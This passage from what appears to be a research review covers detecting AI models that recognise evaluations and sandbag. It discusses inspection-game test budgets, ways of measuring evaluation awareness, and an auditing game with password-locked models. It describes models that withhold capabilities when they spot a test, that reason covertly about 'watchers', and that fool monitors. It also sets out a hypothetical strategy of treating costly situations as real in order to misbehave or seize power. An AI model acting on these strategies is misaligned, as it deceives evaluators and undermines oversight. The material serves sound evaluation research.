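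This conclusion seems slightly too strong, because it assumes that a misaligned system is certain to pass every test. Suppose that there is money for at most one test, that the probability of misalignment is 60%, and that in real use each side gains 1 from the behaviour it prefers and loses 1 from the other. An inspector who ignored the test would never release the system and would get 0. Now suppose that the inspector instead releases the system untested one time in three and otherwise tests it first, while a misaligned system behaves well in its first episode one time in three and misbehaves in the second. Neither side can gain by changing its plan. A good test result lowers the probability of misalignment from 60% to 33%, and the inspector's expected payoff is 0.2.

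A random number of tests can have some value without commitment, but only if both sides randomise with exactly the right probabilities. Commitment is a much more dependable basis for screening a system that remembers its tests, but screening a system with imperfect recall doesn't require it.

### How many tests for each real use

A cruder rule, which appears in neither of these papers, gives a number that an evaluator can compare with a test budget. Suppose a system gains g each time it uses a dangerous capability outside a test. If it uses the capability in a test, the evaluator notices with probability 1 − β, and the system then loses L. The system recognises a share r of the tests and never uses the capability in those, but it cannot tell the rest from real use.

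If there are t tests for each real use, every real use comes with t(1 − r) unrecognised tests on average. Using the capability in all of these episodes gains g and costs t(1 − r)(1 − β)L. The system therefore withholds the capability in unrecognised episodes once

t > g / [L(1 − β)(1 − r)].

Below this ratio, the system uses the capability whenever it doesn't recognise a test, so unrecognised tests can reveal it. Above the ratio, the tests deter the system from using the capability in real situations, but they don't reveal it. The table takes g = 1, L = 3 and β = 0.3. Its last column applies only below the ratio.

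| Recognition rate (r) | Tests per real use needed to restrain the system | Tests needed for a 95% chance of revealing the capability |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0.48 | 3 |
| **0.9** | 4.8 | 42 |
| **0.99** | 48 | 427 |

Restraint requires more tests the more the system is used, while the number needed to reveal the capability stays the same. For a system with 10,000 real uses and a recognition rate of 0.99, restraint would take about 480,000 tests. A widely used model handles far more conversations than that, so most evaluations probably fall well below the required ratio of tests to real uses. They can still reveal a capability with a few hundred tests, if the tests are varied enough that the model fails to recognise some of them.

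A system that few people use, such as a model a company keeps for a few internal projects, could be above the ratio. Further tests would then only add to the clean results. An evaluator who wants to know what the system can do might learn more by running fewer tests or by reducing L, for example by adding safeguards after a discovery instead of retraining the system.

The rule assumes that the system never mistakes real use for a test. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to sort conversations into tests and real use, it labelled nearly all traditional tests correctly but also took 5% of real conversations for tests. Such mistakes could matter a lot when tests are rare. With one test for every 1,000 real conversations, about 54 real conversations would look like tests for each actual test. A system that took this into account would conclude that even an apparent test was probably real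 use. With the numbers in the table and a recognition rate of 0.99, it would use the capability in apparent tests as long as there was less than one test for every 39 real uses. But evaluators should not rely on this, because many of the mislabelled conversations came from users who were casually trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments, and these would seldom resemble a test of breaking into computer systems.

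The rule also assumes that real use carries no unmistakable sign that it is real. If 90% of real uses do carry one, the system can use the capability in those cases without any risk, and it only has to weigh the other 10% against the tests. The ratio for r = 0.9 then falls from 4.8 to 0.48. With only a tenth as many tests as before, the tests stop revealing anything, while the system still uses the capability in 90% of real uses.

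A third assumption is that the system decides each episode separately, with a fixed loss L. The coding assistant, however, would lose the entire release if it failed one test. At the assistant's best rate of misbehaviour, the release was worth about ten insecure programs, so L was about 10 and the critical ratio g/L was 0.1. The developer ran 1,000 tests for 10,000 real uses, a ratio that was also 0.1, which is why the assistant randomised. If it planned to misbehave more often, it would have more to lose from a failed test and so more reason to hold back. Planning to misbehave less often would have the opposite effect. Because the rule treats L as fixed, it predicts a sudden switch where the fuller model has a gradual one.

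Finally, the last column of the table counts each test as a separate chance that the system will fail to recognise one. Suppose the developer with ten checkpoints runs 400 tasks in each of its three evaluations. If the system recognises each task independently with a probability of 99%, it will miss about 12 of the 1,200, and the evaluations will almost certainly reveal the capability. But the tasks in an evaluation often share a format, and the system may recognise either the whole evaluation or none of it. The chance that it misses at least one of the three evaluations is then only 3%, and probably lower if all three are of the same kind. Three different kinds of evaluation on announced dates would then be more useful than three copies of the same one on secret dates.

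## Measuring and reducing recognition of tests

So far, we have treated the recognition rate r as known. In practice, an evaluator has to estimate it, and two common methods can give estimates of 0% and 100% for the same model on the same test.

A recognition rate means little without the share of real conversations that the model mistakes for tests. A model that classified everything as a test would have a recognition rate of 100% but couldn't tell tests from real conversations. Researchers therefore often report the AUROC, which combines both numbers. It is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect discrimination gives 1.

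### Asking the model

The simplest way to measure recognition is to show the model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test or from real use. Needham and colleagues tested nine leading models this way in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), using 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) report in *EvalDetectBench* that the best AUROC in that study was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agents, which carry out tasks with tools.

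Li and colleagues then questioned twelve more recent models about 413 tests and 333 real conversations. The AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored higher than its predecessors.

The same AUROC is compatible with different values of r. Suppose a model scores each conversation by how much it seems like a test, and the scores for tests and for real conversations follow two bell curves of equal width. An AUROC of 0.89 then fits a model that recognises 54% of tests and mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, but it also fits one that recognises 96% of tests and mistakes half of real conversations for tests. The difference is how high a score the model requires before it treats a conversation as a test, and a strategic model might adjust that threshold according to what it stands to lose.

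The results also depend on how the question is worded. On two benchmarks, GPT-5.4 classified at most 5% of the transcripts as tests when asked about the motive behind the interaction, but more than 89% of the same transcripts when asked about their origin. Needham and colleagues chose five questions that suited GPT-4.1 and used them for all nine models. Li and colleagues instead chose up to five of twenty questions for each model separately, which raised the AUROC by as much as 0.08.

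The real conversations used for comparison also distort the measurement. Different AI models wrote the answers in them, and which model wrote the answers explained 11% of the variation in how test-like the conversations seemed. Conversations with answers from Claude models looked more like real use to every model that read them. Li and colleagues therefore recommend using real conversations in which the answers come from the same model family as the model under test.

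They treat the result of direct questioning as an upper bound, since a model that can't spot a test when asked probably won't spot it unprompted. That seems right for an honest model, but one that sandbags on dangerous tasks might also sandbag on this question. Li and colleagues say that nobody has tested whether models answer it honestly. As with capabilities, a high score is better evidence that a model can recognize tests than a low score is that it can't.

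### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor, usually another model, can search this text for remarks about being tested. Unlike direct questioning, this method finds cases where a model recognizes a test without being asked about it.

In September 2025, Schoen and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that such remarks had become more frequent while OpenAI trained its o3 model. On alignment tests, their share rose from 2% to 20.6% during one stretch of training, which was meant to improve capabilities and included no alignment tests. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a follow-up published by OpenAI, adds that the share on capability tests stayed at zero throughout.

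The follow-up also counts metagaming, a broader category in which a model reasons about grading or oversight outside the scenario it was given, whether or not it decides that the scenario is a test. Metagaming increased on capability tests as well as alignment tests. In at least one test it increased while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning does not explain that increase.

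Li and colleagues cite a rise in test recognition from 20% to 80% over the training of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. An evaluator with ten checkpoints should therefore not assume that one measurement holds for all of them. Reading the reasoning or asking a few questions about saved transcripts takes much less work than a full evaluation, so the evaluator could do it at every checkpoint.

An experiment by Williams and colleagues at OpenAI shows how much these remarks understate recognition. They applied three measures to the same set of conversations with GPT-5.2. For the first, a separate copy of the model read each finished conversation and classified it. For the other two, monitors read the reasoning GPT-5.2 had produced during the conversation. The "replayed" conversations are real ones in which the model wrote a new last answer.

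| Conversations | Classified as tests when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning contains metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Real use** | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| **Replayed real use** | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| **Tests for scheming** | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| **Tests for cheating on tasks** | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| **Public coding test** | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| **Public mathematics test** | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |
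| **Private question-answering test** | 98.9% | 0% | 0.8% |
| **Private coding test** | 99.5% | 0% | 16.9% |

Suppose that a capability test is as recognisable as the tests for scheming, and that an unrecognised test misses the capability 30% of the time. An evaluator who estimated r from the remarks would get 26.8% and plan five tests for a 95% chance of revealing the capability. Estimating r from the direct question would give 99.99%, and the same chance would require about 43,000 tests. The true value of r probably lies in between, because the copy that classified the conversations could read them to the end, while a model under test has to recognise the test before it acts.

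A model can recognise a test without mentioning it. According to Li and colleagues, models that don't write out their reasoning comment on being tested less than 1% of the time, but their behaviour doesn't clearly suggest that they are unaware of it. Even when a model does comment, a monitor may not understand it. During training, o3 increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" to refer to oversight, and the researchers noticed this only by reading many transcripts themselves.

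Later training may also stop a model from mentioning that it is being tested without stopping it from recognising the test. In one test that gives the model a reason to falsify records, o3's metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% between the end of its capability training and its release, and its misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya don't yet know whether the model stopped thinking about oversight or only stopped writing about it.

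System cards from 2026 suggest that test recognition remains a problem. In May, Anthropic described "concerning hints" related to evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.8. In June, it reported that Claude Sonnet 5 commented on being tested significantly more than earlier models did, and that evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5 was significant and "not always verbalized".

### Looking for recognition inside the model

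A model's output doesn't always show that it has recognised a test, so researchers also look for signs of recognition in its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) did this for six open-weight models in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*.

Researchers built a linear probe from 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model that it was talking to a real user, and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They subtracted the activations for the evaluator prompt from those for the user prompt and averaged the differences over the pairs, which gave a direction in activation space. The probe scores any new prompt by how far its activations point in that direction.

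At its best layer, the probe separated ordinary chat prompts from the questions of an honesty test with an AUROC above 0.7 in all six models. Heidari and colleagues also collected three answers to each of 1,000 questions from the honesty test. For every model, however, at least 93.9% of the answers contained no sign that the model was aware of being tested, and at most 0.2% mentioned it explicitly.

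The probe also failed to predict which questions would prompt a remark. The correlation between its score and the remarks never exceeded 0.19, hardly better than for a random direction. The models may recognise many tests without saying so, or the probe may respond to the style of a benchmark question, which a model can register without concluding anything from it. There were too few remarks to distinguish these explanations easily. An evaluator should treat a probe's score as a warning sign, not as an estimate of r.

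Two of the six models have public checkpoints from several stages of training. In both, the probe worked to some extent on the base model, before any training as an assistant. Its accuracy rose after the first round of that training and then changed little. Testing only early checkpoints would therefore not avoid the problem.

Probes require access to the model's internals. Developers have this access for their own models, but outside evaluators often have only the customer interface and must then rely on the other methods.

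### Comparing tests with matching real work

If tests and real conversations differ in subject, a model can tell them apart by subject alone. To address this, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built tests from logs of its own staff's real sessions with the coding agent Claude Code (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). It had a model summarise each task, then reran the tasks in a simulated environment, with another model playing the user and producing the tools' output.

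On these ordinary tasks, the models could hardly tell simulated sessions from real ones. They were given one of each side by side and had to pick the simulated one. The best model, a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time, and most of the others were right less than half the time.

The institute then used the same environment for its actual tests, which gave models a chance to sabotage safety research. All the models could distinguish these tests from real sessions more easily, because the tasks were more sensitive than the staff's usual work. Souly and colleagues therefore distinguish awareness that comes from the environment from awareness that comes from the task. Better simulation reduces the first kind but has little effect on the second.

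The second kind is a particularly serious problem for evaluators of dangerous capabilities, since a request to break into a computer system is suspicious in any environment. Souly and colleagues argue that if the same request occurred in real use, the model would suspect a test there too, so its behaviour in the test would still indicate its behaviour in real use. This is only a partial answer, because a model that withholds a capability whenever it is suspicious may drop its suspicion when a real request comes with a long and convincing history.

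Their results also show that a model's remarks about being tested can be a misleading measure of whether it recognizes tests. The Opus 4.5 preview mentioned the possibility of a test in 17.1% of cases when it could reason first, compared with 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. Yet when asked directly, it was slightly better than Sonnet 4.5 at picking out the sabotage tests. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the institute couldn't read its reasoning.

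The simulation can also hide a model's awareness that it is being tested, because the model running the simulation may rewind the conversation and try another approach if the model under test refuses or voices suspicion. This partly resembles Ofria's filter for digital organisms, since it keeps the conversations in which suspicion doesn't show. Souly and colleagues think the effect is small with current models, and they report figures for all attempts as well as for the last one.

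### Recognising a test and acting on it

A model that recognises a test may still do its best. If it recognises a share r of tests and changes its behaviour in a share a of those, recognition distorts only a share r × a of all tests. For example, if a model recognises 99% of tests but withholds a capability in only a tenth of those, about 10% of the results are affected. With the miss rate of 30% used above, four tests would then be enough for a 95% chance of revealing the capability, provided the model decides afresh each time. If it withheld the capability in every test it recognised, 427 tests would be needed.

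A model can reason more about tests without misbehaving less in them. o3's reasoning about tests increased about tenfold during capability training, but its rate of misbehaviour showed no consistent fall in the tests that Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined most closely. Souly and colleagues also saw models raise the possibility of a test and then continue as if the situation were real.

A model that recognises a test may also behave better because it is being watched, or worse because it treats a simulation as having no consequences. An evaluator who knows only that the model recognised the test can't tell which way to correct the result. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of one of Anthropic's models because the model referred to being tested so often that the results seemed unreliable.

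Incentives also seem to affect how much a model reasons about being tested. In one of the o3 tests, the model learned that a score above some threshold would block its release, and its remarks about the evaluation became much more frequent during training. There was no such increase when the researchers reversed the rule so that a low score would block release. The first case matters most for sandbagging because the model had something to gain from a poor result.

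The most direct way to estimate the effect of recognition is to suppress it inside the model and see what changes. Researchers can use the probe's direction for this too. In a technique called steering, they add some amount of the direction to the model's activations during a conversation, or subtract it from them.

Anthropic suppressed Claude Opus 4.6's internal signs of awareness of being tested, according to passages from the system card quoted by thezvi. This modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, especially cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, but hardly changed other results. It may mean that the model would behave somewhat worse in real use than in tests. Anthropic offers another explanation, that wondering about a test helps the model recognise attempts at misuse, so suppressing it removes a useful safeguard. Thezvi thinks it should not be hard to find out which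 explanation is right.

Steering also has technical limits. In Opus 4.6, it reduced the model's remarks about being tested more than its unspoken awareness of it, so the experiment may underestimate the effect. Heidari and colleagues found that strong steering can damage a model, and one of their models started returning empty answers. In their experiments, steering towards "evaluation" made models comment more often on being tested, but steering towards "real user" did not reliably make them comment less, partly because they already commented rarely.

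These experiments mostly concern misbehaviour. A rise in harmful cooperation under steering does not show that the model was hiding a capability. An unchanged score on a capability test would be reassuring only if the steering had stopped the model from recognising the test.

### Tests built from real conversations

The replayed conversations in the table come from a method that doesn't require writing tests. Williams and colleagues cut off a real conversation after one of the user's messages and let the new model write the next answer, so everything the model reads comes from real use. GPT-5.2 judged these replays to be tests about as often as it did untouched conversations.

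Replays also let the developer forecast how often a new model will misbehave and compare the forecast with what happens after release, a check that ordinary tests lack. Across several releases of GPT-5 models, Williams and colleagues looked at types of prohibited content whose frequency had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replays predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 comparisons, whereas a set of deliberately difficult prompts did so in 7.

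Replays were less successful at forecasting actual rates. For GPT-5.4, across all types of misbehaviour combined, they did no better than assuming that rates had not changed since the previous model. The largest error involved what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses a web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had looked something up. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay system and the real one, which may be fixable.

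Replays of real conversations are better suited to measuring what a model tends to do than the most it can do, which limits their use for testing dangerous capabilities. Users rarely ask for a working cyberattack, so replays give a model few occasions to show that it can produce one. An evaluator could start from real conversations close to the dangerous task, such as legitimate security work, but would still have to add the request for the attack itself. Replays can also miss rare failures, since one that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays.

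Agents are harder to replay because they read files, run programs and contact other services. Williams and colleagues took about 120,000 sessions of OpenAI employees working with the company's coding agent and had GPT-5.4 simulate the tools' responses. A second system based on GPT-5.4 then compared the real end of a session with a simulated one. At first it mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to guessing, once the simulator had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and a read-only connection to outside services. A more capable model might still notice differences that GPT-5.4 missed.

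Outside evaluators usually have no access to a company's conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried substituting WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent data. This is accurate enough to show roughly which problems are common. A public body that needs more precision would have to obtain recent data from the company it is inspecting and check that the company had not chosen which conversations to include.

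### Hidden tests, private tests and giveaway features

An evaluator can also mix unannounced tests in with real tasks. A company that already uses a model for its own research could give it a prepared assignment with the same files, tools and colleagues as its real ones. Customers could also test a released model through the public interface, where the developer would have trouble telling these tests from ordinary use.

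Besides realism, another advantage is that when real tasks greatly outnumber tests, even a suspicious-looking task is probably real, as in the earlier calculation with one test per thousand conversations. However, it is difficult for the evaluator to prevent the assignment from having real consequences without making the precautions visible.

There is little published evidence on how well models recognise such tests. Ivanov, who builds alignment tests meant to avoid recognition, claims in a forum comment that models could not distinguish his tests from production data. His claim needs an independent check with models that were not used to refine the tests.

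The two private tests in the table were about as recognisable as the public ones, at 98.9% and 99.5%. Keeping questions secret stops a model from memorising them, but the model can still recognise them as exam questions.

Secrecy does protect against leaked answers. Anthropic revised a score for Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a public test of web research, after finding three more cases in which the model had reached the answer in an unintended way. The score fell only from 83.97% to 83.73%, but three such answers could change the score much more on a small test of a dangerous capability.

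Some of the features that give tests away are crude, so removing them seems promising at first. GPT-5.2's explanations for its classifications often mentioned the format, such as exam-style questions. Evaluators can rewrite these as requests a user might plausibly make. In the AISI study, Sonnet 4.5 judged sessions from the improved environment less test-like than sessions from the standard version of the same software 74% of the time.

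The gains may not last. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) finds that larger models rely less on format and more on context to recognize evaluations. Models of similar size also differ. On a benchmark of professional tasks, GPT-5.4 tended to discount signs of an evaluation and consider the work itself, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated those signs as decisive. Removing every feature that one model mentions may therefore leave in place the features that another model uses. Evaluators need to measure recognition again after each change and for each new model.

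### What ordinary use can reveal

An inspector can take measurements during real use instead of making a test look like real use. Researchers exposed the cheating in the Volkswagen case by measuring the exhaust of cars on ordinary roads. A car produces exhaust on every journey, and nothing about these journeys would have led the software to treat them as tests. The difference between the road measurements and the test results was evidence of the cheating.

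Replays before release, followed by measurement after release, make it possible to compare how often an AI model misbehaves in tests and in real use. If it misbehaves much more often in real use, and the tests match real use in every other respect, recognition of the tests is a likely cause. Anthropic's monitoring of Opus 5 inside the company covered only real use. Without a matching test, the low rate of misbehaviour it found can't show whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

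The comparison is harder for capabilities, because a car produces exhaust whenever it runs, while a model can go for months without anyone asking it for a cyberattack. An evaluator can still compare related skills. If a model regularly repairs complicated software for customers but fails at simpler repairs in a security evaluation, the evaluator has reason to suspect that the test score is too low. The gap would not prove sandbagging, since customers help the model and choose tasks that suit it.

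### Situations that are too expensive to stage

According to one argument, realistic tests will eventually fail against a sufficiently capable and strategic system, however carefully evaluators remove the clues. Even if the system found no mistake in the test, it could estimate how much its situation would have cost to stage. A list of exam questions costs almost nothing, so it may well be a test. Months of work on a company's internal projects, with thousands of consistent documents and colleagues who react sensibly, might cost more than any evaluator would pay. The system could behave well whenever an evaluator could afford to stage its situation, and treat every other situation as real.

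Cost would then be an unmistakable sign that a task is real, like the green flag in the coding example. This is most worrying for important work, which usually requires a lot of genuine information. Every invented detail must also agree with the others. A hundred invented facts form 4,950 pairs that could contradict each other, and a thousand form almost 500,000. The evaluator has to make every pair consistent, because the system can recognize the test from only a few contradictions.

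One reply is that a simulator can invent details when the model asks for them, so nobody has to build the whole world in advance. The evaluator can pause the model while checking that the new details are consistent with earlier ones. The results for OpenAI's coding agent suggest that this already works for single steps of ordinary programming. They don't show that it would work over weeks, when each answer has to be consistent with all the earlier ones.

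The work needed to make a test realistic also depends on who runs it. An outside researcher would have to invent an AI company's internal data, but the company already has it. Even the company's test has to diverge from reality at some point so that the model's actions do no harm, and that divergence may be hard to hide from the model in a complicated project.

Evaluators could also give the system less information, both in tests and in real use. Restricting information only in tests would make them easier to recognize, since the system could identify a real task by its free access to information. Restricting it everywhere works for some jobs, but a system that runs a company has to know a great deal about the company.

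Another reply is that a model cannot be sure of the date. Evaluators might test an old model years later, when staging a test has become much cheaper, so a cautious system has reason to doubt its estimate of the cost. That doubt is a weaker deterrent if acting now would prevent the later test, as a successful seizure of power might.

The inspection game also suggests that a few convincing tests can reveal a hidden capability even when they are too few to deter the system from using it. Suppose that staging a convincing project costs $100,000, that the evaluator has $1 million, and that the system works on 1,000 real projects of the same kind. The evaluator can afford ten tests, or 0.01 per real project. With the payoffs used for the earlier rule, deterring a system that recognised none of the tests would take 0.48 per real project. The system would therefore use its hidden capability at every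 such opportunity, including in the staged projects. Even if each test had a 30% chance of missing this, three tests would give a 97% chance of discovery.

So a system that assumes convincing tests are too expensive to run is vulnerable to an evaluator who occasionally runs one. If evaluators did this regularly, the system would learn to expect it and might hold back even when an opportunity was real, which would at least limit the harm in real use. The argument still applies fully when evaluators cannot run even one convincing test, for example because the opportunity depends on a war or another event they cannot stage. In such cases, clean test results provide almost no evidence about a system of this kind. The evidence on stable goals gives little reason to think that any current model reasons this way consistently.

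### The danger of testing on live systems

The easiest way to make a test realistic is to let the model act on real systems, but then any harm it does is also real. Anadolu Agency (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The evaluations dated back to April, so the public learned of them up to three months later.

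A faulty boundary between the test environment and real systems is especially dangerous when the model believes that it is in a test. A model that would hesitate to attack a real company may see no reason to hesitate in an exercise, and an evaluation of hacking ability rewards it for succeeding. Recognizing the test can therefore lead the model to harm outsiders, in addition to making the results less accurate.

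Evaluators can reduce the risk by simulating outside services or allowing the model only to read from them, as Williams and colleagues did. Evaluators also need to check the boundary before each evaluation and monitor it while the model works. Both precautions make realistic tests more expensive, so an evaluator with money for three full evaluations may have to run fewer or less realistic ones.

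## Finding a capability that is being withheld

A model that recognises a test may still fail to hide its capabilities. An evaluator may uncover them by elicitation, which means using prompts, tools or training to bring out the model's best performance. Good elicitation lowers the non-detection probability β, and some methods work even on a model that recognises every test.

Sandbagging is hard to identify because it is underperformance relative to the model's true ability, which, as Haroen and colleagues point out, the evaluator may not know. The evaluator can try to recover the capability by raising the model's score, or to detect the sandbagging by looking for signs that the model is holding back. Recovering the capability has so far proved easier.

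### The auditing game

The best evidence comes from a contest that the UK AI Security Institute and the research organisation FAR.AI reported in December 2025. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, and a blue team of the same size had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests. Taylor and colleagues describe the rules and results.

The red team made two of the five models sandbag by password-locking them, which means training a model to underperform unless its input contains a particular trigger. Supplying the trigger proves that the ability is still there, and the rules required the trigger to raise the score by at least 10 percentage points on at least one test. The other three models did not sandbag, but the red team chose or trained them to look suspicious. The tests covered reasoning, coding, science questions, hacking exercises and noughts and crosses.

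The table gives the blue team's estimates of the probability that each model was sandbagging. The team had 160 person-hours in phase 1, when it could not train the models, and another 80 in phase 2, when it could.

| Model | What the red team did | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cedar (sandbags)** | Trained a Llama model with 70 billion parameters to imitate one with 8 billion | 25% | 96% |
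| **Oak (sandbags)** | Trained the same large model to fail at hacking exercises and overuse double negatives | 93% | 49% |
| **Baobab (honest)** | Trained a model to overuse double negatives and repeat the answer options | 92% | 92% |
| **Maple (honest)** | Trained a model to switch languages now and then while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| **Yew (honest)** | Padded the small Llama model with 300 layers that do nothing | 95% | 95% |

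For a verdict to be correct, the blue team had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for a sandbagging model and at 50% or less for an honest one. Taylor and colleagues think this rule led the team to exaggerate its estimates. In phase 1, the team was right about one of the five models. It suspected all three honest models and concluded that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was sandbagging. Its correct verdict, on Oak, rested partly on the wrong test, because the team was more suspicious of Oak's reasoning, where Oak was not sandbagging, than of its hacking.

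In phase 2, the team correctly identified Cedar as withholding a capability and Maple as honest, but it wrongly judged Oak honest. It classified two of the five models correctly, fewer than the three it would have got right by calling every model honest.

An earlier trial game with simpler models had gone better. The blue team caught one of two sandbagging models in 40 person-hours and raised no false alarms.

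### Ten methods and two sandbagging models

The teams tried ten methods in all, three of them only after the game, when they already knew the answers.

| Method | Cedar | Oak | Honest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reading transcripts for implausible mistakes** | Missed | Some suspicion | Many false alarms |
| **Trying prompts that might raise the score** | Missed | A gain of 8 points | Many false alarms |
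| **Having the model write the user's next message** | Missed | Missed | Varied results |
| **Probes for deception** | Found | Missed | Some false alarms |
| **Probes for sandbagging (after the game)** | Found on some tests | Missed | Unclear |
| **Adding noise to the weights (after the game)** | Weak signs | Weak signs | Gains without sandbagging too |
| **Sparse autoencoders (after the game)** | Some signs | Some signs | Not tried on these three |
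| **Training on the same test** | Found | Found, but only after the game | Some gains |
| **Training on a different test** | Found | Missed | Some gains |
| **Training the model not to refuse requests** | Missed | Missed | No gains |

The first three methods use only the text that a model produces, and all three failed on Cedar for the same reason. The red team had trained Cedar to match the small Llama model's answers and its probabilities for each next word, so it made the mistakes that a weaker model would make. In the trial game, by contrast, a model that had learned to underperform from explicit instructions sometimes made errors that were obviously intentional.

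The blue team tried sixteen system prompts as well as worked examples, expecting the sandbagging models to improve more than the others. But Cedar, which was sandbagging, improved less than Yew, which was not. The prompts that helped honest models varied from model to model and were sometimes unrelated to the task (the set included Bible verses).

Part of the problem was the comparison with other models. When Taylor and colleagues later compared each model with the version the red team had made it from, the sandbagging models generally showed larger gains from prompting. Developers usually have earlier versions of their own models to compare, but outside evaluators usually don't. The comparison is useful only if the earlier version was not already sandbagging.

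Expectations can produce a false alarm, as they did with Yew. Yew was a small model and performed like one, but it ran slowly and appeared to have 73 billion parameters. The blue team found it suspicious that Yew kept repeating commands that had failed. An evaluator who expects a new model to be strong could easily mistake ordinary weakness for concealment in the same way.

### Training on a single correct answer

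The most successful method was supervised fine-tuning, in which the evaluator trains a model on examples of correct answers. For each test, the blue team chose a question that a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, reliably solved and the model under test reliably failed. It fine-tuned the model on a single solution to that question for up to 64 passes, tested several versions saved during training, and kept the one that scored highest.

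Training on one solution to a hacking exercise can hardly teach a model to hack. But it changes whatever stops the model from producing the correct answer, which is presumably the concealment if the model already has the ability. Cedar's score on the hacking exercises rose from 31% to 59%, compared with 58% when the red team supplied the password. Its score on the reasoning test rose from 75% to 92%, compared with 90% with the password. Oak's hacking score rose from 28% to 64%, but this result came too late for the game because the blue team ran out of time to train models on tasks that use tools.

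Honest models also improved. Baobab went from 55% to 65% on the science questions. The small Llama model, which the blue team knew to be honest and used as a reference, went from 61% to 71% on reasoning. These gains made it hard to tell sandbagging from ordinary underperformance.

An honest model often scores below its ability because it misunderstands the format, calls a tool incorrectly or reasons carelessly. A demonstration can correct these faults. Keeping the best of several saved versions also favours lucky scores. Noughts and crosses had a further flaw because the opponent always replied to the same moves in the same way. A model could win every game by copying the demonstration, and Baobab's score jumped from 28% to 98%.

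Such a gain is a false alarm if the evaluator is asking whether Baobab was sandbagging, but the higher score is still the better measurement of what Baobab can do. Only a gain like the one in noughts and crosses is misleading on both questions, because copying a sequence of moves does not show that the model can play.

This is why Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training to developers mainly for removing sandbagging. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* adds that detection still matters, because a model that sandbags may be deceptive in other ways.

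To check whether a demonstration taught the skill, an evaluator can give the same training to a model that almost certainly lacks it. In a run with ten checkpoints, this model might be checkpoint 1. If the training raises checkpoint 1's score as much as checkpoint 10's, then checkpoint 10's gain is weak evidence of a hidden capability.

### How large a gain should raise an alarm

The published scores show the trade-offs an evaluator faces in choosing a threshold. Excluding noughts and crosses, a model scored at least 4 points below its password-unlocked level in five cases (Cedar on four tests and Oak on one). There are also 14 cases from the three honest models and the reference model.

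| Smallest gain that raises an alarm | Sandbagging cases found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| **5 points** | 5 of 5 | 8 of 14 |
| **9 points** | 5 of 5 | 3 of 14 |
| **15 points** | 4 of 5 | 0 of 14 |

A threshold of 15 points misses only Cedar's coding score, where the password added just 4 points. But it is easy to choose a good threshold when the answers are already known, and five cases are too few to estimate β. The threshold would also miss a model that withheld a small but important part of its ability. No threshold works if noughts and crosses is included, because Cedar gained 41 points there and Maple, an honest model, gained 54.

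Training can also fail if it uses the wrong test. Cedar sandbagged almost everywhere, so training it on a science question raised its score on the hacking exercises by 17 points. Oak sandbagged only on the hacking exercises, and training it on reasoning or coding did not raise its score there, which the blue team took as a reason to clear it. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests recovered none of the withheld capability, although earlier studies had some success with this method, often using examples closer to the test.

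### Looking inside the model

Researchers can use probes to look for deception as well as for awareness of a test, which the previous section covered. The blue team told each model to play an honest or a dishonest character, recorded its activations as it processed true and false statements, and trained a simple classifier to tell the two apart. The team then used the classifier to score the model's activations during the tests.

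Cedar's scores were high on many tests, more consistently than any other model's. But the blue team gave this little weight because double negatives also raised the scores of Baobab, an honest model, and the team could not correct for this. The team was also unsure whether its probes had learned to detect deception or something else.

The team had one useful check, which was to tell each model to sandbag and see whether the probe's score rose as the test score fell. The probe's score did not rise for Oak, so the team disregarded that probe. A model can fail a hacking exercise without stating anything false, which may be why a probe trained on true and false statements works poorly on such exercises.

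*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites findings by Natarajan and colleagues that probes behave differently in different models and generalise poorly across types of deception.

Sparse autoencoders split a model's activations into many features, each with a short description of when it is active. In Cedar and Oak, the most active features included some for programming errors, hedging and refusal. These are not clear evidence that the two models were hiding a capability, because the honest model from which the red team made them showed a similar sign. That model's most active feature during the tests concerned refusing unethical requests, although it had refused nothing.

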